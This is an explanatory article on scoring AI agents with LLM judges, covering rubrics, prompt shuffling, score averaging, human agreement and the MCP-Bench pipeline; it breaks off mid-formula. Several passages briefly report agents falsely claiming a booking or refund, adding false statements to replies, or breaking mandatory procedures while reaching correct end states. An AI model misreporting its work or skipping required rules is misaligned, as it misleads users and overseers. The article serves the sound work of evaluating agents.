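# Scoring AI agents with LLM judges: rubrics, prompt shuffling, score averaging and agreement with humans

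## What an LLM judge does when it scores an agent's work

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another AI system's output against written criteria. It returns a score or a verdict, usually with an explanation. Developers first used LLM judges on chatbots, where the judge had only an answer or two to read. They now also use them on AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools, for instance to search a database, run code or click through a website. Agents are harder to grade because the judge has to work from a record of what the agent did, and the agent's own account of the result may be false.

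A small task shows what such a record contains. *τ-bench* (2024) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in which an agent does customer service for a shop or an airline while a second language model plays the customer. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of human verdicts on LLM judges, includes the opening of one retail task. The customer wants to exchange two items from a recent order. The agent calls a tool that finds customers by name and postcode, the tool returns a customer ID, and the agent calls another tool to fetch the order. It then has to apply the shop's rules, make or refuse the exchange, and tell the customer.

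An agent run is one attempt like this, from instruction to final answer. The trace, which many authors call a "trajectory" or "transcript", records the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines the outcome as the final state of the environment, which is distinct from both the run and the trace. For example, an agent may end its run by writing that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

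### When code can do the grading

A short program can score some tasks without an LLM judge. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, runs the project's own tests, and a fix passes if the failing tests now succeed and the others still do. When a task has one exact answer, code can compare strings or numbers. *τ-bench* checks both the database and the agent's replies. Its reward for a run is r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 only if the final database is identical to a target database, and r_output is 1 only if the replies contain all the information the customer needed. Each factor is otherwise 0, so a run that fails either check scores 0. Anthropic recommends using code wherever it will do the job because it is fast, cheap and gives the same result every time.

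An automatic checker can still be wrong. Pisupati and colleagues found a data task that asked for average prices without saying how many decimals to keep. The agent wrote 400.75, the reference file held 400.7475035663338, and the checker rejected a correct answer. Anthropic reports a similar problem with CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed overly rigid number matching, repaired ambiguous tasks and gave the model a less restrictive software harness, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the matching alone.

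Scoring with code can also be too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench*. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is then an unchanged database, so an agent that quits immediately passes.

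### When it cannot

Other tasks have no single end state to compare against. One task in *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is to plan a week-long hiking and camping loop from Denver, with campsites, drive times and weather, all backed by real data. Many itineraries would meet the request. Research reports are even harder to score, because what counts as comprehensive depends on what the reader wants the report for, and experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive.

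A correct end state also does not show that the agent worked well. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that a final-state check is a single yes/no test, which misses efficiency and the quality of the interaction with the user. Anthropic tried using code to compare the trace with a prescribed sequence of tool calls, but found this too brittle because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not think of. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose not to record reference routes in *MCP-AgentBench* for the same reason.

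Many benchmarks therefore use both code and an LLM judge. In Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund agent, code checks that the refund went through and that the conversation stayed within ten turns, while a judge decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, the judge works from the code's output. Code lists the differences between databases, and the judge decides whether a discrepancy violates the completion criteria. This division seems sensible because code can identify exactly what changed, while the judge can recognise when a difference in rounding or wording is harmless.

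### Ways of asking for a verdict

An LLM judge can score one run by itself (pointwise judging), or compare two and pick the better or declare a tie (pairwise judging). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that established LLM judging, describes the tradeoffs. The number of pairs grows quickly, so comparing 20 agents with one another on a task takes 190 comparisons, against 20 pointwise scores. But pointwise scores can miss small differences, and they may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging is prone to answer-order bias, in which the judge favours an answer because it comes first or last.

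Either kind of judge can also receive a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with candidate answers, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. The wrong answers misled it, even though it could often solve the problems itself. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately beforehand and put that solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3.

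A bare pointwise prompt asks the judge for one overall score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook (Roitman, 2026), gives a typical example that asks the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The judge writes out its reasoning first but combines all three qualities into one number, so an accurate but muddled answer can score the same as a clear but mistaken one. In rubric-based judging, the judge instead gives a separate score or verdict for each criterion in a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with rules for scoring them. Each described level on a scale, such as "Score 3: partly complete", is called a score option. An axis is a group of related criteria whose scores the evaluator averages.

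*MCPEval* (2025), a framework for testing tool-using agents, has a rubric of ten criteria, each scored from 0.0 to 1.0. Six concern the process: planning, the order of actions, choice and use of tools, adaptability, efficiency, and keeping track of constraints. The other four concern the outcome: whether the result covers the requirements, and whether it is accurate, complete and useful. An agent can score well on one group and badly on the other. For example, it might plan well but fail because a tool is broken, or make forty needless calls and still reach the right answer.

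Anthropic leans towards scoring an agent's outcome rather than its process, on the grounds that process rules punish creativity. Guo and colleagues score only the outcome. Their judge sees the user's request, a reference answer and the agent's final answer, and returns pass or fail. But a failing grade does not show a developer where the run went wrong. Pisupati and colleagues therefore study judges that work step by step, flagging and explaining errors, with access only to what the agent had seen by that point. Process can also be harder for people to agree on. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that human graders agreed less with each other, and with LLM judges, on the soundness of an agent's validation plan than on its final output.

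### Reliable and wrong

A read is one request to the judge, and it returns one set of scores. Reliability is how consistently repeated reads of the same run give the same score. Validity is how well the score measures what its users want it to measure.

Suppose the correct score for a run is 5 out of 10, and a judge gives it 8 on each of five reads. This judge is perfectly reliable but scores the run three points too high. Another judge gives the same run 3, 7, 5, 4 and 6. Its individual reads are unreliable, with errors of up to two points, but their average is exactly right.

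We can write a score as t + b + e, where t is the score the run deserves, b is systematic error, which is the same on every read, and e is random error, which changes from read to read and averages out to zero. Averaging n independent reads divides the variance of e by n but doesn't change b, so the expected squared error is b² + σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of e. If b = 3 and σ = 1, the expected squared error is 10 for one read, 9.2 for five and just over 9 for a thousand, because averaging doesn't reduce the 9 that comes from b².

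Real LLM judges can be consistent and still biased. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve of them on student essays. Nine reached the study's reliability threshold of 0.80 with a single read, and the other three needed two. But each judge's scores were off in its own direction, and the paper concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." The particular numbers may not transfer from essays to agent traces, but averaging a judge's repeated scores still reduces random error without removing the judge's bias.

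A judge can also give steady scores because it misses changes that should affect them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on texts from four domains, each with small edits. Some edits changed only the style, and others changed the quality the judge was asked to measure. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their ratings steady after style edits, but only 0.319 for changing them after quality edits.

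Systematic error distorts a ranking when it is larger for some agents than for others. If a judge adds three points to every run, it still puts the agents in the right order, so the error doesn't matter to someone who only wants a ranking. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a harmful case from a system of several cooperating agents. The judge was meant to count false assertions, but it was asked whether a statement conflicted with the facts, so it also marked down agents that were only reporting a teammate's mistake. Such reports were more common in some of the set-ups being compared than in others, which biased the comparison. Three capable judges made the same error. More reads or a better model would not have helped, because the error was in the question the judge was asked.

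Errors caused by the order of items in the prompt are systematic while that order stays fixed. If the evaluator reorders the rubric for each read (prompt shuffling), some of that error varies between reads, and taking the mean of the scores (score averaging) can shrink it.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Much of the confidence in LLM judges comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, had 80 two-turn chat questions on subjects from creative writing to maths. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81%.

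Those percentages leave out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a human 66% of the time and two humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, so some comparisons were easy to judge.

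The result was real and made large-scale evaluation of chatbots affordable, but it only concerns which of two chat answers people prefer. Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a pointwise judge, and it again reached 85%, but they converted its scores into wins and losses before comparing them with the human votes. Ignoring the top of the scale, a judge that added three points to every answer would have done just as well, so the 85% isn't evidence that an answer scored 8 deserves an 8.

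Judge models have improved a great deal since. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of difficult answer pairs, a GPT-4o judge scored about 57%, little better than guessing, while Roitman reports 93.1% for GPT-6. But this test also uses pairs of answers. In a trace, whether a step was sensible depends on everything before it, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate a computer, has traces with hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. Its judge has to work out which subgoals each step serves and whether the step makes progress. By comparison, GPT-4 in 2023 sometimes lost track of an assistant's earlier reply when the two turns of a chat came in separate prompts.

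Agent traces also take people longer to check than chat answers. A graduate student can read two chat answers in a few minutes. The annotators whom Pisupati and colleagues employed, each with over ten years' experience in data science, needed about 20 minutes for a customer service trace and 30 for a data analysis one, and traces from SWE-bench take around two hours. The annotators checked only errors that a judge had already flagged, so their review did not cover errors that every judge missed. Of 1,131 flags from three judge configurations, they upheld both the location and the explanation in 555.

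## One pipeline from execution trace to final score

MCP-Bench is a good worked example because Wang and colleagues, most of them at the consultancy Accenture, published the judge's full prompt and most of the scoring procedure along with the results. They released the benchmark in August 2025 and presented a revised version at the ICLR conference in 2026. It is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. MCP-Bench gives agents 104 tasks and connects them to 28 servers, including Google Maps, a medical calculator and an I Ching divination service, which offer 250 tools in total.

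### From a task to a trace

OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, wrote the tasks. It identified which tools produce data that other tools need, then wrote tasks around those dependencies. An automatic filter kept only tasks rated at least 9 out of 10 for solvability and at least 5 for usefulness. The model then rewrote each detailed task as a vague, chatty request that leaves out the tools and steps, and people inspected the results. Of the 104 tasks, 56 need one server, 30 need two and 18 need three.

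The Denver camping loop needs three servers: Google Maps, Weather Data and National Parks. The user wants to visit the three parks in Colorado, Utah or Wyoming that are closest by drive time. The seven-day agenda should include park alerts and a warning on any day when the chance of rain is above 50%. The user also asks for visitor centre hours, campsites, hotels within about 20 km of a nearby town or landmark, and the distance, drive time, elevation change and directions for every leg. Wang and colleagues make the choice of tools harder by attaching ten irrelevant servers to each task, which adds more than 100 tools.

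The agent works in up to 20 rounds. In each round it plans one or more tool calls, which run in parallel, then sees the results and decides whether to continue. Some tools return very long outputs, so a summarising step shortens them before they enter the trace. When the agent stops, it writes a final answer from everything it has gathered. GPT-5 averaged 10.6 rounds and about 82 tool calls on tasks with more than one server.

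Wang and colleagues fix the version of each server's code so the tools stay the same, but many servers fetch live data. A seven-day forecast changes every week, and a park can close a road overnight. A reference itinerary written in August would be wrong by September, so the judge has to compare the agent's claims with what the tools returned during that run.

### What the code checks

Code computes three rates from the list of tool calls in the trace:

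- Tool name validity is the share of all calls that name a tool that exists.
- Schema compliance is the share of those valid calls whose parameters fit the tool's required format, for example a number where the tool expects a number.
- Execution success is the share of all calls that return a valid result without a runtime error.

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls while planning the Denver trip (these counts are invented). One call names a tool that doesn't exist, two have badly formed parameters, and three more fail when they run. Name validity is 39/40, or 97.5%. Schema compliance, which excludes the call to the nonexistent tool, is 37/39, or 94.9%. Execution success is 34/40, or 85%. The average of the three is about 92.5%.

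These checks catch malformed calls but not pointless ones. A request for the weather in Miami passes all three if the agent spells the city correctly and gets a forecast back, even if the task didn't need one. The execution rate can also fall through no fault of the agent, because a correct request to a live service can time out.

In the August 2025 version, Wang and colleagues listed a fourth code-based dimension, dependency compliance, but gave no formula for it. The 2026 version drops it from the list of metrics, although the introduction still mentions a check on dependency order. The results in both versions contain only the three rates above. The judge scores the handling of dependencies.

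### What the judge receives and scores

The judge, o4-mini by default, receives the vague request that the agent saw, the final answer, the number of rounds, a summarised trace and the list of available tools. It also receives the detailed version of the task and the analysis of dependencies between steps, neither of which the agent saw. Wang and colleagues fixed o4-mini as the judge in their published code, so anyone reproducing their scores has to use the same model.

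The judge scores six criteria, grouped into three axes, from 1 to 10. The Denver examples in the last column are illustrations, not part of the rubric.

| Axis | Criterion | What a score of 9–10 requires | In the Denver task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Task fulfilment | 90–100% of requirements completed | All seven days have a plan, with directions for each leg |
| Task completion | Grounding | 90–100% of claims supported by tool outputs | The drive times match what Google Maps returned |
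| Tool usage | Tool appropriateness | 90–100% of tools well chosen for their subtasks | Campsites come from the parks server, not a general map search |
| Tool usage | Parameter accuracy | 90–100% of calls with accurate, complete parameters | The forecast request has the right place and number of days |
| Planning effectiveness | Dependency awareness | 90–100% of dependency chains handled correctly | The agent finds candidate parks before it compares drive times |
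| Planning effectiveness | Parallelism and efficiency | Under 10% redundant calls, and 90–100% of parallelisable tasks run in parallel | The agent requests the three parks' forecasts in one round |

The rubric also uses the word "perfectly" in the first five criteria, and the prompt defines it very strictly, which causes problems later. In the reply format, the judge writes a short explanation for each of the six criteria before giving any scores.

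### Turning five reads into one score

Wang and colleagues have the judge read each run five times and score all six criteria on each read. They put the criteria in a new random order each time because earlier research found that judges' scores can change with the order of the rubric. They shuffle the three axes and also the two criteria within each axis. One read might start with planning effectiveness, with parallelism ahead of dependency awareness, and the next might start with task completion. The wording of the criteria doesn't change.

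The calculation for each axis is short:

1. Put the axes, and the criteria within them, in a random order.
2. Send the prompt to the judge and collect six scores.
3. Average the two criteria in each axis and scale the result to between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until there are five reads, then take the mean of the five results for each axis.

Here are five invented reads of one Denver run, showing only the task completion axis:

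| Read | Task fulfilment | Grounding | Axis mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Mean | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

The axis score before scaling is J = (1/5) Σ (fᵣ + gᵣ)/2, where fᵣ and gᵣ are the fulfilment and grounding scores on read r. Every step is an equally weighted average, so the order of averaging makes no difference. The mean of the axis column is 6.7, and so is the mean of 6.4 and 7.0. This holds only if every read returns both scores. If read 4 had lacked a grounding score, the evaluator would have needed a rule for handling the gap, and different rules would give different answers.

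The five axis means range from 6.0 to 7.5, although they all score the same run. An evaluator who took only one read might have reported either number. The final average of 6.7 doesn't show that spread or the difference between the two criteria, so it makes sense to keep all ten scores as well.

Wang and colleagues write that they normalise scores to the range 0 to 1, but they don't give the formula. If they divide by 10, the Denver run gets 0.67. If they map 1 to 0 and 10 to 1, it gets (6.7 − 1)/9, or 0.63. Dividing by 10 seems more likely because they elsewhere describe the judge's task completion score as on a scale of 0 to 10, but that isn't conclusive. The choice of formula wouldn't change the order of agents on an axis, but it would change what a published score means. GPT-5's 0.339 for parallelism and efficiency corresponds to an average of about 3.4 out of 10 under the first formula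 and 4.1 under the second.

In August, Wang and colleagues described the final judgment score as an average of "five" axis-level scores, which fits the five reads, but the 2026 version changes "five" to "four". The new number most likely refers to the four groups in the overall score, since the judge scores only three axes and the 2026 version still specifies five shuffles.

### Rebuilding the overall score

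The leaderboard ranks 20 models by an overall score. Wang and colleagues explain in an appendix to the 2026 version that this is the unweighted mean of four group scores, one for the code-based checks, which they call schema understanding, and one for each of the three judged axes. They don't say how the three code-based rates combine, but a simple average comes within 0.001 of GPT-5's listed score. GPT-5's rates of 100.0%, 99.3% and 99.1% average 0.995. Its two task completion scores, 0.677 and 0.828, average 0.753, and the same calculation gives 0.758 for tool usage and 0.494 for planning. The mean of the four group scores is 0.750, compared with 0.749 on the leaderboard.

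The same calculation reproduces the overall scores of all 20 models to within 0.001. Five of them show how the parts combine:

| Agent's model | Code checks | Task completion | Tool usage | Planning | Mean of the judged axes | Published overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.995 | 0.753 | 0.758 | 0.494 | 0.668 | 0.749 |
| o3 | 0.988 | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.476 | 0.625 | 0.715 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.995 | 0.615 | 0.680 | 0.435 | 0.577 | 0.681 |
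| Qwen3-235B | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.700 | 0.449 | 0.579 | 0.678 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.921 | 0.278 | 0.331 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.428 |

Recalculating the overall score can also reveal mistakes. In discussing their results, Wang and colleagues report a dependency awareness score of 0.76 for GPT-5, but the leaderboard lists 0.649. Using 0.76 would give an overall score of 0.764, which doesn't match the published one, so they must have used 0.649.

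All 20 models score near the maximum on the code checks, averaging between 0.918 and 0.995, while their means on the judged axes range from 0.263 to 0.668. The overall score is C/4 + 3J/4, where C is the code-check score and J is the mean of the judged axes. If two agents have the same C, the gap between their overall scores is therefore three-quarters of the gap between their J scores. GPT-5 leads Llama 3.1 8B by 0.405 on the judged axes but by only 0.321 overall, even though it also does better on the code checks. Llama's overall score is 0.428, and more than half of that comes from the code checks. An agent whose tool calls passed every code check but were useless would still get 0.25 from the code checks alone.

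This compression shrinks the noise in the judge's scores in the same proportion as the real differences, so it doesn't by itself make those differences harder to detect. It mainly affects readers, who see 0.749 against 0.428 and may conclude that the weaker agent is a bit more than half as good. The code checks can also decide the order of agents with similar scores. Qwen3-235B is slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on the judged axes, but Claude Sonnet 4 ranks higher overall because 98.8% of its tool calls ran successfully, against 94.8% for Qwen. If we leave the code checks out, these two swap places, as do Llama 3.1 70B and Amazon's Nova Micro, and the rest of the ranking stays the same. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that other weightings leave the order essentially unchanged.

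Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the code checks barely separate the strongest models, but defend them as sanity checks that show whether an agent failed because of a malformed call or a bad plan. That is a good reason to run the checks and publish the results, but a weak one for making them a quarter of the final score. For the Denver task, a developer would learn more from separate figures for how many calls worked and how good the itinerary was.

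### Conflicting rules in the judge prompt

The arithmetic is simple and mostly well documented. The instructions for producing the six scores are the weaker part of the pipeline. Wang and colleagues wrote a long, detailed judge prompt, and they report that human graders agreed with its scores more than with those from a prompt without the explicit rubric. But the prompt gives the judge several ways to score the same performance, and these sometimes produce different scores.

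Each criterion has score bands based on the percentage done well. A separate table then converts the defect rate, meaning the percentage done badly, into a score. There are also worked examples. This is how they compare for task fulfilment:

| Requirements met | Score band | Defect-rate table | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9–10 | 9–10 | 9 |
| 85% | None | 7–9 | None |
| 80% | 7–8 | 7–9 | 8 in one place, 7 in another |
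| 60% | 4–6 | 5–7 | 6 |
| 40% | 4–6 | 3–5 | 4 |
| 5% | None | 0–3 | None |

The row for 80% has the clearest contradiction. An example about fairness between simple and complex tasks gives a 7 for one error in five steps, while the examples for individual criteria give an 8 for meeting 16 of 20 requirements. Both are 20% defect rates, so if an agent meets 16 of 20 requirements in the Denver task, the judge can return either score and still follow the prompt. No score band covers 85%, and the bottom row allows a score of 0 on a scale that is supposed to start at 1.

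The bands for parallelism and efficiency have a different kind of gap. A score of 7 or 8 requires both 20–30% redundant calls and 70–80% of the parallelisable work done in parallel. An agent with 5% redundant calls and 75% parallel work fits no band, even though it makes fewer redundant calls than the 7–8 band specifies and meets the condition for parallel work. In the 1–3 band, meeting either condition is enough, so an agent that makes no redundant calls but runs less than 30% of its parallelisable work in parallel belongs there.

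A more serious problem is the definition of "perfectly". To count as perfectly executed, a piece of work needs the optimal tool, ideal parameters, no redundant calls, proper error handling, efficient execution and concise output. If anything is missing, the piece counts as 0%. Wang and colleagues give the example of a task completed correctly but with one redundant call. Suppose the Denver request contains ten requirements and the agent meets all ten, but repeats a tool call while working on five of them. Its itinerary is complete and correct, but only 50% of the requirements count as perfectly completed, so task fulfilment falls in the 4–6 band.

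The rule also makes the judge count one mistake several times. Redundant calls have their own criterion, but they can also lower the other five scores because those criteria use the word "perfectly". This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues find the groups of scores strongly correlated, though better agents would probably do better on everything anyway. When they inspected GPT-5's planning failures on single-server tasks by hand, they found that 22.6% involved redundant steps, typically two or three extra ones.

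Other instructions pull against each other as well:

- The judge must ignore verbosity, but concise output is a condition of perfect execution. Meanwhile, the agent's own prompt asks for a comprehensive answer that highlights how the different tools and servers contributed.
- The judge should accept that the agent's reading of the vague request may differ from the detailed task and still be valid. It must nevertheless score task completion and tool choice against the detailed task, which the agent never saw.
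- The judge must map each score to an exact percentage range. It must also "default to 4–5" without strong evidence for more, expect most runs to score 4–6, and treat scores of 8 or above as exceptional.

The prompt is probably strict to keep scores away from the top, since a judge that gave nearly every run a 9 would be useless for comparing agents. But whether an instruction about where most scores should fall is accurate depends on how well agents perform, so it may become wrong as they improve. Under the score bands, an agent that meets 80% of the requirements should get a 7 or an 8, regardless of how other agents do.

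Strict scoring also complicates one of the main conclusions Wang and colleagues draw from the benchmark, that models remain weakest at planning. No model scores above 0.36 for parallelism and efficiency, and their manual inspection of GPT-5 found real failures to run independent calls together. The low scores could reflect poor planning, a harsh rubric, or both, and the scores alone can't show which because the same prompt produced all of them.

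Shuffling and averaging don't fix any of these problems. Shuffling reorders the axes and criteria but keeps their wording, so all five reads contain the same definition of "perfectly", the same instruction to default to 4–5 and the same two answers for a 20% defect rate. If o4-mini chooses 7 every time, the five reads agree and the results don't show the conflict. If it chooses 7 on three reads and 8 on two, the average is 7.4, which matches neither example. Someone has to decide which rule is right and edit the prompt.

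Consistently scoring one criterion 8 instead of 7 can change a model's rank on this leaderboard. If the scaling divides by 10, one extra point on a criterion in every read of every task adds 0.1 to that criterion's score, 0.05 to its axis and 0.0125 to the overall score. If only Claude Sonnet 4 received those extra points, its overall score would rise from 0.681 to 0.694, moving it from fifth place to third.

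## Choosing the evidence the judge reads

A judge can only score what its prompt contains or what it can look up. Whoever sets up the evaluation therefore has to choose the evidence before writing any criteria, and every choice hides some failures. Take an invented task in which a customer asks a shop's agent to refund a broken kettle:

| Evidence | A failure it can reveal | A failure it can hide |
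|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The agent doesn't mention when the money will arrive | The agent says it made a refund but didn't |
| Full trace | The agent paid before checking eligibility | The payment system cancelled the refund later |
| Summarised trace | The agent never looked up the order | The agent looked up the wrong order number, which the summary omits |
| Final state | The refund is for the wrong amount | The agent misinformed the customer about the returns policy |
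| Screenshots or files | The refund letter cuts off the customer's name | The agent sent a second letter that no screenshot shows |

### Final answers and full traces

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much a judge misses when it sees only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. A script handled every request correctly at a simulated support desk, and Mohammadi then put a single fault into each of several copies of its runs. The resulting test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. Four of these types, such as refunding a customer without the required eligibility check, leave the final reply unchanged.

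The reply-only judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of those four types. Its prompt for each faulty run was identical to its prompt for the clean run, so it couldn't have detected any of these faults, and it flagged the clean versions just as often. When the same model read every step with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

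Even with the full trace, the judge usually missed another type of fault, in which the agent follows the procedure but adds a false statement to its reply, for example that it has also cancelled a subscription. Mohammadi used four such statements. The step-checking judge caught one of them all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In 11 of its misses, it mentioned the false statement and accepted it. A judge that reads the whole trace therefore probably needs a separate instruction to compare the reply with the steps, although Mohammadi didn't test one.

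These planted faults also differ from the ones agents make. When Mohammadi had the Qwen model handle 60 requests itself, a rule-based checker found 13 failed runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 failed runs, but also 18 of the 47 that passed. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the failed runs and 4 of the passing ones. The share of failed runs flagged was higher than the share of passing runs flagged by 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking judge, so seeing the trace gave no clear advantage in this small sample.

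### The state the agent leaves behind

Some failures don't appear in the trace. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives the example of an agent that emails a slide deck to a group, as the user requested. The trace looks like a routine internal email, but the group includes an outside address. A judge can only discover this by looking up the group's members.

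Checking only the final state also misses some failures. For a bank's customer service agent, the outcome check in *CXBench* (2026) confirms that the agent filed a dispute about the right transaction, but not whether it first gave the customer the required disclosures. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a correct end state that an agent reaches by breaking mandatory rules "corrupt success". *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that this work found procedural violations in 27–78% of the runs that *τ-bench* counts as successes.

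Some of these violations matter more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*. The most common violation it describes is an agent writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. The rules forbid this, but it doesn't necessarily affect the result. Skipping an identity check would be much worse. If a procedure matters, the judge needs the trace as well as the final state.

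A judge can also inspect the state the agent left behind. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges that only read the record of a run with judges that could use tools to gather more evidence. For tasks with files, databases and office software, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the environment to its final state. For web research, the judge could search for sources. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs. It scores judges by F1, which combines the share of accepted runs that succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge accepted.

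Tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 on database tasks, perhaps because a database trace already records most of the relevant queries and results. This approach requires an environment that the evaluator can restore, so Shi and colleagues left out research tasks whose answers change quickly and office tasks that didn't replay to the same state.

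Code can also inspect the final state. In *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026), agents build business software, and the tests log in to the running application and send it requests. Ren and colleagues warn against shallow checks because an agent can produce all the expected files and still get the business logic wrong.

### Screenshots and other views of the work

For an agent that operates a desktop computer, much of the evidence is visual. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,373 examples, each consisting of an instruction and a screen recording. The recordings had a median length of 121 steps. People made them by following pairs of similar instructions, so swapping the instructions within a pair matches each one with a competent recording of a slightly different task. In one example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording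 shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting it correctly. A judge that concentrates on whether the export worked will accept this recording.

The best judge on the difficult part of the benchmark was GPT-5.5 working as an agent that chose which screenshots to open. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successful and unsuccessful recordings, was 80.9%, compared with 68.6% when it received the whole recording in one prompt. Qwen 3.6 27B scored higher with the whole recording (77.6%) than when it had to search (70.4%). Newer models may search better, but evaluators should test both methods with their own judge.

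Giving judges more evidence doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues gave judges screenshots, the accessibility tree (a text description of what is on the screen), or both. On Excel tasks, judges did best with both, but on Word tasks they did best with screenshots alone. On PowerPoint tasks, they did about as well with the accessibility tree alone as with both.

### What gets lost in long traces and summaries

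Traces can be too long for the judge to read in one prompt. *TRAIL* (2025), which tests how well models find errors in agent traces, had traces at least twice as long as some models could accept. Larger context windows solve that problem, but the judge must still find and connect the relevant evidence.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found that models were worse at identifying the critical error in a failed run when the trace was longer. Its annotators marked 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run, but only one error per run was critical. The agents later fixed 62% of the other errors. A judge that finds an error therefore also has to check whether the agent fixed it, possibly many steps later.

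Long runs can also mislead judges. According to *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a run if many harmless, helpful turns came before it. Pairwise judges lost the most accuracy as traces got longer, probably because they had to read two traces at once.

Shortening the trace can remove evidence the judge needs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied judges that check the values an agent puts into its tool calls. They gave the judges only the last few steps and the first 1,000 characters of each tool output, because deployed systems often trim context in similar ways. In one car rental task, the agent correctly copied a vehicle ID from a search result. The ID first appeared at character 2,946, so the judges couldn't see where it came from, and all four judges whose verdicts the paper shows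 rejected it.

Ma and colleagues set each of seven judges to accept 80% of correct values overall. On this benchmark, the judges accepted correct values 56–81 percentage points less often when the source was in text the evaluator had removed than when it was visible. Restoring the full history closed much of the gap for the three judges that received it.

A summary written by a model can lose the same details, and the loss is harder to notice. MCP-Bench's judge reads a summarised trace. If the summary said only "the agent retrieved the drive times", the judge could not check whether a drive takes four hours or six. The summary may also include the summariser's opinion of the run. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) tells its summariser to record the goal, the material explored, the edits and the overall path, without inferring whether the work was correct.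 It uses the summaries to predict benchmark scores rather than to judge runs, but the same instruction would suit summaries written for a judge. Evaluators who have to shorten a trace should also keep the exact tool inputs and the outputs on which the final answer depends, and ideally let the judge open the original.

### Reference answers and reference plans

Reference answers helped GPT-4 grade maths, and they also help judges check tool calls. Ma and colleagues had a separate model read the full history and write down the value it expected, without seeing the agent's value. Adding the expected value to the prompt improved every judge they tested. But a misleading reference can cause errors. When they added excerpts from the history that happened to contain the agent's wrong value, three of four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, and the fourth accepted 2.

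*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing judges a reference plan, meaning the correct plan for the task. It used 3,808 synthetic tool-calling tasks from 15 business fields. Each task offers 8 to 19 tools, and the reference plan uses 2 to 5 of them. Each request has easy, medium and hard versions, which become vaguer but keep the same reference plan. Five models produced plans, and six judges scored each plan with and without the reference in the prompt. The judges saw the request, the tool descriptions and the proposed calls, but no tool outputs, so the benchmark tests how judges score plans, not completed runs.

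Judges gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four metrics: choice of tools, parameters, order of calls, and coverage of the request. Code scored the same metrics by comparing the plan with the correct one. Alignment measures how close the two sets of scores are:

alignment = 100 × the mean of (1 − |p − ℓ|)

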